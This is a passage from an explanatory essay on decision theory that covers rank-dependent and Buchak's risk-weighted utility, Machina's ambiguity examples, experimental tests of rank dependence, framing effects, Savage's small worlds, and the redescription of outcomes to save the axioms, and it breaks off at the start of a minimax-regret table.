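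Tversky and Kahneman adopted rank dependence in 1992 for *cumulative prospect theory*, now the leading descriptive rival to expected utility. They measured outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and gave losses more weight than equal gains. Their weighting curve is steep at both ends, so unlikely extreme outcomes get more weight than their probabilities. Among gains, a 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of about 0.055, and a 1% chance of the worst gets about 0.09. This overweighting helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

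### Buchak's claim about rationality

Kahneman and Tversky wanted to describe how people choose, whereas Buchak uses Quiggin's formula to argue about how they may rationally choose. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she starts from the idea that rational people take the means to their ends. To do so under uncertainty, a person has to settle how much she wants each outcome and how likely each one is. Buchak thinks she must also settle how far gains in the better states can make up for losses in the worse ones. Her answer is given by the function r, where r(p) is the weight she gives to benefits she would get only in the best states, whose total probability is p. Expected utility theory requires everyone to set r(p) equal to p. Buchak sees no reason why rational people must all do this, when they are free to differ in what they want.

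The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two people who would each take one cup of coffee over a coin toss for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants to be sure of having some coffee. Expected utility theory implies that both get less from the second cup than from the first, which is false of the second drinker. Buchak's theory can describe both. The first drinker could have utilities of 0, 1 and 1 for no cups, one and two, with r(p) = p, and the second could have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, with r(p) = p². Both would value the coin toss at 0.5, but if one cup replaced Allais's 100 million and two cups his 500 million, the first drinker would choose A and C, and the second A and D. Buchak's representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy her axioms, they determine the probabilities and r uniquely,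 and the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. The difference between the drinkers is therefore fixed by their preferences, not by an observer's choice of description.

A result by the economist Matthew Rabin strengthens her case. Many people would turn down a coin toss in which they lose $100 on tails and win $110 on heads. If an expected utility maximizer would turn it down at any level of wealth, each extra $210 of wealth must reduce the value she places on a further dollar to at most ten-elevenths of what it was. This decline compounds so quickly that she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 and winning any sum, even billions. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally also rejects the small bet, because −100 + 0.25 × 210 is below zero. But she will risk $1,000 on a coin toss if she could win more than $3,000. Attributing all caution to the declining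 value of money can therefore have absurd consequences that Buchak's theory avoids.

Philosophers have raised several objections to her theory. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, shows that people who violate the principle can end up following a dominated strategy over a series of choices. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory*, argues that the value of an option should be one's best estimate of the utility it will bring. Suppose one bet pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays 1 if it lands tails. With r(p) = p², each is worth 0.25. One bet will pay 1 and the other 0, so as estimates of the payoffs, these values have a total squared error of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Estimating 0.5 for each is more accurate, with a total squared error of 0.5 however the coin lands.

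Buchak's defenders can accept this and deny that 0.25 is an estimate of anything. The second coffee drinker may estimate that the coin toss will bring her one cup on average and still prefer the certain cup. Pettigrew's argument shows how to estimate utility, but it doesn't show that two options with the same estimated utility must be equally good. He also argues that a person who dislikes risk can count it as part of the outcomes, so her choices fit expected utility theory.

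Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk Writ Large*, raise a problem that is harder to answer, because it uses Buchak's own formula. An outcome includes everything the person cares about, and winning 100 million francs doesn't settle how the rest of her life will go, so A is no longer certain. Suppose the rest of the Allais chooser's life will add anything from 0 to 10 units of utility, with every amount equally likely whatever she wins. If r(p) is still p², A is now worth 4.33 and B is worth 4.41, while D is still worth more than C (3.50 against 3.43). She chooses B and D, as if she were maximizing expected utility. With these numbers, she shows Allais's pattern only if the rest of her life can vary by less than about 0.3 units, under a third of what the 100 million would add. Thoma and Weisberg find that one natural way of filling in the wider gambles even makes the preferences in Buchak's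 model risk-seeking.

She could reply that people reasonably set the rest of their lives aside when they consider a single gamble. But the theory would then need a rule for what to set aside, because its recommendations depend on that choice. The coffee drinkers still show that disliking risk is different from getting less out of each extra cup. Thoma and Weisberg's argument is compatible with that distinction, but it undermines the claim that the right way to express it is to weight outcomes by rank over everything a person cares about.

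### Machina's counterexample

The economist Mark Machina thought that rank-dependent theories might face the same trouble with ambiguity as the theory they replaced. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms* (2009), he gave two examples. In one, 100 balls carry numbers from 1 to 4. Fifty of the balls have a 1 or a 2, and the other fifty have a 3 or a 4, but you don't know how many have each number.

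| Bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Q | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| P′ | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Q′ | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Q pays exactly $4,000 on half of the balls, so all of its ambiguity is in the other half. P has some ambiguity in each half, but neither half mixes $8,000 with nothing. A person could reasonably prefer either bet. P′ and Q′ are P and Q with the numbers reversed, and reversing the numbers doesn't change what you know about the urn, so if you prefer Q to P, you should prefer Q′ to P′.

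Choquet expected utility rules this out. Q differs from P only in paying the top prize on 3 instead of 2, so you can prefer Q only if 3 has a greater weight than 2. But P′ differs from Q′ in the same way, so you must then prefer P′ to Q′. Anyone who treats the two halves of the urn alike must therefore be indifferent. L'Haridon and Placido tested the example in 2010 and found that more than 70% of people violated the condition behind this result.

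Maxmin does no better if the set contains every possible mix of balls. In the worst case, each of the four bets pays $4,000 on half of the balls and nothing on the rest, so the rule values them equally. *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido, 2011) shows that Machina's examples count against four popular models besides Choquet's: maxmin, the mixture of worst and best cases, *variational preferences* (which let less plausible probabilities count at a penalty), and the *smooth model* (which averages over the possible probabilities in a way that penalizes spread).

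Two other models fare better. Siniscalchi (2008), in *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*, argues that the example shows what is distinctive about his *vector expected utility*, which adjusts a best estimate for exposure to each separate source of ambiguity. Dillenberger and Segal (2015) show that Segal's model of lotteries over lotteries accommodates all of Machina's examples. The model predates the examples by 22 years, so Segal can't have designed it to fit them. Chen and Schonger (2019), in *Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion*, add some evidence that the two kinds of violation are related. They tested another of Machina's examples, in which independence implies indifference, and found that people who were consistent in Allais's problem were more likely to be indifferent.

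### Do weights depend on rank?

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum went after the feature that Quiggin's repair was meant to protect. Here is one of his pairs.

| Gamble | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| First | 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12 |
| Second | 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12 |

The first gamble dominates the second. Both are variations on a gamble with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. The first replaces part of the chance of $12 with a chance of $14, while the second replaces part of the chance of $96 with a chance of $90. Yet *Stochastic representation decision theory* cites an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which about 70% of people chose the second. If people prefer more money to less, no rank-dependent theory can account for this choice, whatever its weights and utilities.

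*Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2008), by Birnbaum and colleagues, includes this example among five "new paradoxes". In another, experimenters split the outcomes further so that the two gambles can be compared prize by prize, and the majority switches to the better one. Birnbaum had predicted such violations from a rival model that gives each line in the list of outcomes its own weight.

These results count against cumulative prospect theory as a description of how people choose, but not against Buchak's theory. Hardly anyone defends choosing a dominated gamble, and people avoid one when they can see that it is dominated. *Complex economic decisions from simple neurocognitive processes* reports that 201 of 205 participants preferred a 99% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $1 to the same prizes with the chances reversed.

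Bernheim and Sprenger tested rank dependence more directly. One of their lotteries pays $X with a 40% chance, $24 with a 30% chance and $18 otherwise. They raised the $24 to $29 and asked participants how far the $18 would have to fall to cancel out the improvement. The size of that drop measures how much the $24 matters relative to the $18. They then varied X. When X is above $29, the $24 is the middle outcome, and when X is between $18 and $24, it is the best. Based on a weighting curve fitted to the same people's simpler choices, the $24 should have a weight of about 0.21 as the middle outcome and 0.33 as the best.

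Across three sets of probabilities, curves like this implied changes of 22% to 46%. The observed changes were between −3% and +3%, and the data ruled out any larger than 7%. People's answers responded to changes in probability in a curved way, so their weights weren't equal to the probabilities, but the weights didn't depend on rank. When one prize was split into two slightly different ones, people valued the lottery noticeably less, which neither version of prospect theory predicts. Bernheim and Sprenger, who ran this test, suggest that people dislike complicated lotteries.

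Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that the experiment measured shortcuts rather than preferences. By their count, people answered 980 questions about nearly identical lotteries, for little more than a 30% chance of a few extra dollars. Abdellaoui and colleagues think people ignored the shared prize X, which took up the most prominent column on the page. Weber and Kirsner found rank dependence in 1997 when they asked people to price such lotteries instead of choosing between them. Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg found it in 2007 with larger sums and a design meant to discourage shortcuts, although some of their weights also changed when ranks did not. On complexity, Abdellaoui and colleagues found seven further studies in which people preferred lotteries with more outcomes, and only two in which they preferred fewer.

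Bernheim and Sprenger had foreseen the objection about ignoring X. In a second experiment they changed all three prizes, leaving nothing to ignore, and still found no effect of rank. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) report that the result also holds under procedures changed to address the critics' concerns. Wakker (2024) continued the dispute, accusing Bernheim and Sprenger of using fallacies and wrong citations to cover up earlier mistakes.

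The objection about shortcuts can also be used against defenders of rank dependence. The sure-thing principle recommends ignoring what two options share. If people do this because they are bored, it tells us little about their preferences. But critics could equally say that people who choose A and D would ignore the shared 89% if they were paying attention. A choice experiment alone can't settle which response is the real preference.

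If r curves upward, as the p² used above does, people should never show the reverse of Allais's pattern, choosing B and C. They should also dislike mixtures of a sure sum and a risky lottery. For example, someone with r(p) = p² finds an 80% chance of a prize worth 1.5625 exactly as good as a certain 1, but values an even mixture of the two at only 0.90. McGranaghan and colleagues published results in 2026 that went against both predictions. Tversky and Kahneman's curve is more flexible because it bends in both directions, but this also makes it easier to fit to results after the fact.

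### Progress or patching

A repair represents progress, rather than a patch for the case that prompted it, if it correctly predicts things its inventors weren't trying to explain and if one change accounts for several difficulties. A failed prediction matters only if it involves a part of the model that the explanation relies on. *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (Dekel and Lipman 2009) points out that every useful model simplifies and is therefore false somewhere. Its example is a model of a cautious insurance buyer, which can still be useful if the buyer sometimes plays poker with friends.

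By these criteria, rank dependence is much better than a patch. It removes only the restriction that weights must equal probabilities, and it keeps dominance. Two people reached it independently from different problems, and the same function r can produce both Allais's and Ellsberg's choices. It has also led to at least one surprising success outside the laboratory. Bernheim and Sprenger describe a study by Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang, who used cumulative prospect theory to score stocks by their past five years of monthly returns. Stocks with high scores later earned less, as you would expect if investors overpay for shares that resemble lottery tickets, and the theory predicted returns much better than expected utility did.

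Its failures are serious, though, because they concern rank itself. If Bernheim and Sprenger are right, the explanation of Allais's choices is wrong even where the formula fits. Zilker and Pachur (2022) complain in *Toward an attentional turn in research on risky choice* that weighting curves leave out how people reach a decision, and they trace many departures from the standard theory to uneven attention. Wakker lists 59 findings that contradict prospect theory but still considers it the best descriptive theory available, because no rival has as many successes.

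The repairs for ambiguity look more like a series of patches. Several were designed around two-outcome bets like Ellsberg's, and five of them failed on the same examples, which only added a third outcome. The exception is Segal's model, which handled the new examples without changes.

The field is less disordered than the number of models suggests, because people use them for different purposes. An economist forecasting stock returns needs a theory that fits what investors do, including their mistakes. A fund manager needs one she can defend to clients, and a philosopher wants to know which choices are rational. Birnbaum's 70% matter a great deal to the economist and very little to the philosopher, whereas Thoma and Weisberg's objection matters mainly to the philosopher.

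But this explanation doesn't cover disagreements within a single job. Maxmin, the mixture of worst and best cases, and Choquet expected utility can imply different choices for the same person with the same evidence, and their supporters have no agreed way to choose between them. On risk, philosophers agree on the alternative formula but not on whether rationality permits it. Mathematically, Quiggin's theory includes expected utility as a special case, much as the version of Euler's formula that counts tunnels includes the original. It is a bigger change as an account of rationality. Under expected utility theory, rational people have no choice about how to weigh good possibilities against bad ones of known probability, and anyone who accepts Buchak's theory has to give up that claim.

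## When the description of a choice changes the preference

Expected utility theory has no axiom about how options are worded. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the missing principle *invariance*, which says that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They say that theorists assume it tacitly in how they define options, rather than stating it as a testable axiom. Two wordings that give the same outcomes and probabilities count as one lottery, so the theory cannot represent a preference for one wording over the other.

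Most of the theory's rivals also assume that preferences don't depend on how a choice is described. Rank-dependent utility drops the independence axiom, but it still assigns one value to each lottery, whatever words describe it. The description test therefore applies to these rivals as well as to expected utility theory.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about people being saved, and another read about people dying.

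| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | ⅓ chance of saving all 600, ⅔ chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| "Die" (155 students) | 400 people will die | ⅓ chance that nobody dies, ⅔ chance that all 600 die | 22% |

In both versions, the sure programme leaves 200 people alive and the risky one gives a one-third chance that everyone lives. Let the utility be 0 if nobody survives and 1 if everyone does. The risky programme has an expected utility of ⅓ in either version. Someone who prefers the sure programme in the "saved" version must give 200 survivors a utility above ⅓, and someone who prefers the risky programme in the "die" version must give them a utility below ⅓, so no single utility function allows both preferences. Quiggin's formula replaces ⅓ with r(⅓) in both versions, so the contradiction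 remains.

Each student saw only one version, so the experiment couldn't show that any one student chose inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

In 2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues) reported a much larger test, in which 6,271 people from 36 samples answered this problem. Eleven of the samples came from outside the United States. The effect was about half its original size (0.60 standard deviations, against 1.13). It was statistically significant in the expected direction in 31 samples and significant in the opposite direction in none. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) compares an effect of this size to raising a success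 rate from 36% to 64%.

The effect doesn't appear every time. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 about loosening COVID restrictions and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But in most of the other pandemic replications Gaines collected, the effect was at least as large as in Klein and colleagues' samples. The effect is clearly real, and its implications for the theory depend on why people's answers change.

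### Mistakes

Tversky and Kahneman think people who choose this way are making an error. They compare it to looking at two neighbouring mountains, where your position may change which one appears taller but not their actual heights. Their best evidence comes from a problem in which 150 people made two choices at once. In one choice, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750.

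Most people (73%) chose both the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in each case. When Tversky and Kahneman wrote out the two combinations for another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

This is an error by the choosers' own standards, since nobody defends taking $10 less. If all framing effects were like this, they would count against the claim that people maximize expected utility, but not against the claim that they should. They would also support invariance, because people who see that the descriptions are equivalent seem to accept that their preferences should match.

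The correct answer is harder to identify in the disease problem. Someone who learns that the two versions describe the same programmes has to change one of her answers, but she can't work out which from the problem itself. Gaines mentions Kahneman's recollection that Tversky tried the problem on public-health officials, who responded to the inconsistency with "embarrassed silence". They evidently felt that something was wrong, but their silence doesn't show which answer they would have given up.

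Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they were told how many patients survived, 18% chose radiation, but 44% did when the same statistics were presented as deaths. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. Kühberger's review found no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing, and only a small effect of skill with numbers.

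### Information in the wording

People may also have a good reason to respond to the wording. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean *at least* 200, and may likewise take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Suppose she expects 50 extra survivors in the first version and 50 extra deaths in the second. She then expects the sure programme to save 250 people in the first and 150 in the second, while the risky programme saves 200 on average in both. If she values every life equally, she maximizes expected utility by choosing as most of the students did. The experimenters were wrong to treat the two versions as the same choice if the students read them this way.

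*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this idea on 1,697 American adults, who each answered four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, people chose the risky option 24% of the time when the problem described gains and 48% of the time when it described losses. When the problem stated both the good and the bad results of each option in full, the figures were 25% and 35%. Incomplete descriptions therefore explain more than half of the effect in this experiment, but not all of it. Earlier experiments with complete descriptions had typically found no effect, though most were small. Joe and Leif (2013) also reported, in *Exactly* on the blog Data Colada, that the effect persists with precise wording.

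The remaining effect could still come from another kind of information. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) say that speakers tend to describe things by whatever has increased relative to a reference point. A surgeon who says that an operation succeeds 70% of the time, rather than that it fails 30% of the time, may be hinting that 70% is better than usual. Sher and McKenzie argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only if the listener can draw no relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice of words. If she can, the two descriptions give her different evidence, and expected utility theory allows people with different evidence to choose differently.

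But information can't explain every framing effect. The people who ended up $10 worse off knew all the sums and probabilities, and they made both choices themselves. Only one of the models DeKay tested accounted for the remaining effect. In that model, "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", which is a reaction to the tone of the words rather than an inference from them. Kühberger also describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one pellet of food or seven, and then offered them four pellets or an even chance of two or six. The starlings' choices shifted much as people's do, though the birds had no words to interpret.

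### Preferences that nobody had settled

An error or a hint can only change a preference that someone already has. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that people often don't have one, because their desires are vague. Suppose someone wants a tasteful flat, and the flats on offer are otherwise equally good. Replacing one ornate door handle never turns a tacky flat into a tasteful one. But a long row of flats, each differing from the next by one small fitting, can run from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful. She is indifferent between any two neighbouring flats but prefers the tasteful end to the tacky end, which violates transitivity. To satisfy transitivity, she would have to prefer some flat to the one next to it, though her desire for a tasteful flat doesn't distinguish between them.

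People may also want several precise things without knowing how to weigh them against each other. Someone looking for a flat might choose a small one near work after an annoying journey. She might instead choose a large one near the countryside if the estate agent's walls are covered in pictures of nature, even though she thinks the pictures shouldn't matter. If her desires don't determine how much extra space would make up for a longer commute, neither choice is a mistake on its own.

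Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that expected utility theory is the correct theory of rationality, and so people ought to have precise preferences. It doesn't follow that there is a particular set of precise preferences that a given person ought to have. Thoma calls this inference the "precision fallacy", and accuses economists of it when they correct people's inconsistent choices in order to measure what is good for them by their own standards. For example, someone who makes both of Allais's choices could become consistent by changing either one. One change would make her more cautious and the other less so, and Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which better reflects her attitude to risk. An economist who chooses for her brings in other values. Thoma points out that some methods for correcting people's choices impose neutrality towards risk, which those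 people may never have accepted.

Thoma doesn't discuss the disease problem, but the argument applies to it. To compare the programmes, the theory needs a single utility for saving 200 people. Suppose a student's concern for human life only narrows this utility to between 0.25 and 0.45. The critical value of ⅓ lies inside that range, so a small difference in wording could tip the choice either way. She could become consistent by always taking the sure programme or always taking the risky one. The theory requires her to settle on a number but doesn't determine which one.

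A defender can reply that logic has the same limitation, since it rules out contradictory beliefs but usually doesn't determine which belief to give up. This is a good answer if the theory is only about consistency, but it is less satisfying if the theory is meant to guide people in pursuing their ends, since many people's ends are too vague for the formula. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, adds that every representation theorem assumes a complete ranking of infinitely many options, and denies that rational people need one. Jeffrey's weaker requirement, that people only have to be able to fill the gaps in their preferences consistently, avoids this objection. But there may be many ways to fill them, and which act is best can depend on the way chosen.

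### One act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value something differently under two descriptions even if you know they describe the same thing. Kühberger retells Bermúdez's example from a Greek play, in which the goddess Artemis demands that Agamemnon sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon can think of the killing as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter. Each description gives him a genuine reason, one for the act and one against it, so his change of attitude doesn't come from confusion.

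Kühberger replies that this defence doesn't carry over easily to cases where the descriptions differ only arithmetically. It is hard to justify preferring a project with a 70% chance of success to one with a 30% chance of failure. And even Agamemnon can't both kill his daughter under one description and spare her under the other. Once he has both descriptions in mind, he has to weigh obedience against her life, and if he reaches a conclusion, a single utility for the whole outcome can express it.

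Perhaps he can't reach one, and each reason seems decisive whenever he thinks about it. That would be understandable and might not be irrational. But he would then be another person with an unsettled preference, and we wouldn't need to say that he rationally holds two opposite preferences at once. The example is therefore better evidence against completeness than against invariance.

### Savage's small worlds

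Even someone with settled preferences has to decide how to describe her problem before she can use the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the states must divide the possibilities so that exactly one state holds, and the same goes for acts and outcomes. But the possibilities can be divided in many ways. The first walker from the umbrella example considered only rain and no rain, and gave getting wet a utility of 0. Suppose she now distinguishes a downpour, which would soak her, from a drizzle, which would only leave her damp.

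| State | Probability | Utility with umbrella | Utility without umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downpour | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Drizzle | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| No rain | 0.4 | 5 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella still has an expected utility of 5, but the expected utility of leaving it at home has risen from 4 to 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.6. She should now leave it at home, though neither the forecast nor her tastes have changed.

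A defender of the theory would say she misjudged the utility of getting wet. Two-thirds of the rain is drizzle, so the correct figure was ⅔ × 4 ≈ 2.67, and 0.6 × 2.67 + 0.4 × 10 also comes to 5.6. In general, if the utility of each broad outcome is the expected utility of the finer outcomes it contains, both descriptions recommend the same act. This is a real advantage of expected utility theory that Buchak's formula lacks, which is why Thoma and Weisberg could change the formula's recommendations by adding the rest of a person's life to the description of the outcomes.

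However, the walker needs the finer description to work out the figure of 2.67, and the finer utilities depend on further details. How bad it is to be damp depends on whether she catches a cold, and how bad that is depends on what she has planned for next week. Savage recognized this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics*, where he wrote that the advice to look before you leap, taken to its extreme, would require a person to choose a single plan for her whole life in light of every possible state of the world. Nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People therefore work with *small worlds*, which leave out most distinctions. Savage admitted that he couldn't formulate criteria for choosing a small world, and suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience that no set of rules could fully capture.

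A person can also satisfy all the axioms within a small world and still get misleading results. Suppose a woman cares only about coffee, values every bag equally, and thinks prices are as likely to double next year as to stay the same. £100 would buy her ten bags if prices stay the same and five if they double, so she will value a bet that pays £100 if prices stay the same twice as much as one that pays £100 if they double. If we describe the outcomes in pounds and use Savage's method, her choices imply a probability of ⅔ that prices will stay the same and ⅓ that they will double. These probabilities fit all her bets on money.

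Now suppose she can choose between ten bags of coffee if prices stay the same and fifteen bags if they double. With the probabilities from the money bets, the first offer is worth 6.67 bags and the second is worth 5. With her actual probabilities of one-half, they are worth 5 and 7.5, so she should take the second. No choice between money bets would have revealed the mistake. Savage knew that small worlds could mislead in this way. He thought people were unlikely to be fooled in practice, but he was disturbed that he couldn't give a workable test for such cases.

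### A fault in the chooser or a gap in the theory

If a framing effect is the chooser's fault, she can correct it by noticing that the two descriptions are equivalent. The people who gave up $10 could do this, and expected utility theory explains their mistake. The theory also passes the description test for the wording of the disease problem, because it recommends the same programme in both versions once the utilities are fixed.

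The walker and the coffee drinker, by contrast, have consistent preferences. They need to know which distinctions to include, and the theory assumes that someone has already decided. This gap is less serious than the fault in the rule about cubes, because a description that includes more of what a person cares about is better than one that leaves it out. A person can add detail until the recommendation stops changing, though she can never be sure that one more distinction wouldn't change it again. A better account of how to choose small worlds could fill this gap without changing the formula, which suggests that the theory is incomplete rather than premature. The freedom to choose a description raises a separate worry, that a defender of the theory could pick whichever one protects an axiom.

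Unsettled preferences are harder to handle by adding to the theory. The framing experiments can't show how common they are, because someone with no preference and someone who misreads the question may give the same answers. To tell them apart, experimenters could show people both versions of a problem and ask whether one answer now seems wrong or whether either would do. If many informed people said either would do and saw no need to settle on one for good, it would be a mistake to treat completeness as a requirement of rationality, and the completeness axiom would have to change.

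## Whether any behavior can be made to fit the theory

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen used an example about cake to argue that there is more to rationality than formal consistency. A guest with first choice of three different-sized pieces takes the middle one. On another occasion, offered only the small and middle pieces, she takes the small one. She breaks the *contraction* condition, under which someone who picks an option from a menu should pick it again from any shorter menu that still contains it. This condition is even more basic than transitivity, because someone who breaks it cannot always be choosing the highest option in a fixed ranking. Yet her behaviour is easy to understand, because she would like more cake but thinks it rude to take the biggest piece.

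One defence of the condition is that Sen described the guest's options badly. At the first party she took "the middle piece when a larger one remains", and at the second she turned down "the middle piece when it is the largest". If these are different outcomes, she never chose inconsistently. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine this strategy of *redescription*, which means dividing outcomes more finely so that an apparent violation of an axiom no longer counts as one. Redescription seems harmless in the guest's case. The content test is to ask what the axioms would still rule out if defenders could use it whenever they liked.

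### Nothing, with regret

People who choose A and D in Allais's problem can make the same defence by appealing to fear of regret. If ticket 1 comes up in Savage's table, the outcome of B is "nothing, with regret", while the outcome of D is just "nothing", since C would probably have paid nothing either. With the outcomes described this way, the sure-thing principle doesn't connect the two choices, so choosing A and D doesn't violate it.

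Howard Raiffa described this move in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that zero was no longer the same as zero. Amos Tversky warned more generally in 1975 that, without constraints, one can always interpret the consequences so that the axioms hold, and the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a recipe that shows how easy this is. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the standard example of intransitive preferences. Replace A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The preferences now form an orderly ranking:

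A when the alternative is B > B > C > A when the alternative is C

The recipe works whatever A, B and C are. Filipović applies it to an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. Nobody would want to call this rational. But if Herb may count "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" as different outcomes, we can't criticize him for violating transitivity. This is why Tversky said that the theory would be empty as advice as well as description.

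### Rules for telling outcomes apart

The obvious remedy is a rule that allows the guest's redescription and forbids Herb's. Philosophers usually discuss such rules using an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be in the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless staying at home and staying at home like a coward count as different outcomes.

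Under Broome's rule, two outcomes count as different exactly when the difference between them would justify preferring one to the other. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice has a good reason to care about the difference, and his preferences are rational. Herb presumably has no such reason. But it is hard to say what counts as a good reason. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Feeling silly may or may not justify a preference, and Broome would need something like a list of acceptable feelings to decide.

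Such a list would change the theory. Many decision theorists hold that rationality forbids inconsistent combinations of preferences but never a single preference on its own. Broome sees that his rule conflicts with this view and thinks the view is untenable for that reason. James Dreier pointed out another weakness in the rule. A reason that would justify someone's preferences may not be the reason she has. If the guest took the small piece because she misjudged the sizes, we can't appeal to good manners to make her choice consistent.

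Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, suggests the rule that two outcomes are different if and only if the agent has a preference between them, which we find out by asking. People can still be inconsistent under this rule. Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so to be consistent he must prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine it, and if he says he would still go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive.

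But the rule allows too much. Herb can also answer questions about imaginary choices, and his answers may be perfectly consistent. He may say he would prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen, and his preferences would then pass Dreier's test without seeming any more sensible. Baccelli and Mongin add that the questions are hard to answer outside simple cases. A person who turned down B may know that she feared regretting it, but she is unlikely to have an opinion about whether the zeros in two rows of a table are the same outcome.

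A third rule, which Lara Buchak draws from Philip Pettit, treats outcomes as different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this rule differs much from Dreier's in practice. The properties people desire are their reasons for preferring one thing to another, so anyone who applies either rule carefully should distinguish the same outcomes. Savage's advice to include everything relevant to the agent has the same result. Herb cares about which shares he is turning down, so a complete description of his options would include those shares.

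Filipović argues that any rule for what counts as a distinct outcome will run into one of two problems. If the rule relies on the agent's own concerns, almost any preferences will satisfy transitivity, because someone who ranks the same thing differently in two comparisons usually has some reason for doing so. If it relies on something else, decision theorists need a further theory of what people may reasonably care about. Filipović would rather give up redescription and accept that transitivity holds only in some domains. It might apply to an investor who wants only money but not to a man choosing a holiday. The axiom would then still rule out some preferences, but it would no longer cover all rational choice.

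The argument doesn't show that a theory of reasonable concerns is impossible. People often agree about which concerns are reasonable, and few would put Maurice and Herb in the same category. But such a theory would replace the idea that rational preferences are simply consistent ones, rather than just add a detail to expected utility theory.

### Working out the redescription in full

Baccelli and Mongin think that people debating the rules overlook more serious faults. Redescriptions are often incomplete. Someone who takes A and sees one of tickets 2 to 11 come up may regret missing 500 million francs, yet the usual redescription includes regret only for ticket 1. Redescriptions also tend to save an axiom by making it irrelevant. If B and D no longer give the same outcome on ticket 1, the sure-thing principle allows people to choose A and D, but it would equally allow the opposite choices.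 A better defence would show that someone who chooses A *must* choose D, given how she feels about regret. Defenders also rarely connect their redescriptions with existing theories of the feelings they appeal to.

Their test is therefore to restate each redescription in the best theory available and see whether it still protects the axiom. The redescription of Sen's guest does moderately well. In a theory by the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, a social norm first removes the forbidden options, and the person then chooses from the rest. On the plate with two pieces, the norm forbids the middle one, so the contraction condition doesn't require her to take it. The theory is complete and describes more than one party, but it avoids a violation only because the condition doesn't apply to her choice. If the pieces were instead labeled by rank, as "largest", "next to largest" and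 so on, the condition would require the guest to take the next-to-largest piece both times, which she does. However, these labels suit only a narrow class of problems.

Baccelli and Mongin first apply *minimax regret* to Allais's choices. Under this rule, a person works out her regret on each ticket, which is how much better she could have done by taking the other option. She then picks the option whose largest regret is smaller. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million francs are 0, 8 and 10.

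| Option | Regret on ticket 1 | Regret on tickets 2–11 | Regret on tickets 12–100 | Largest regret |
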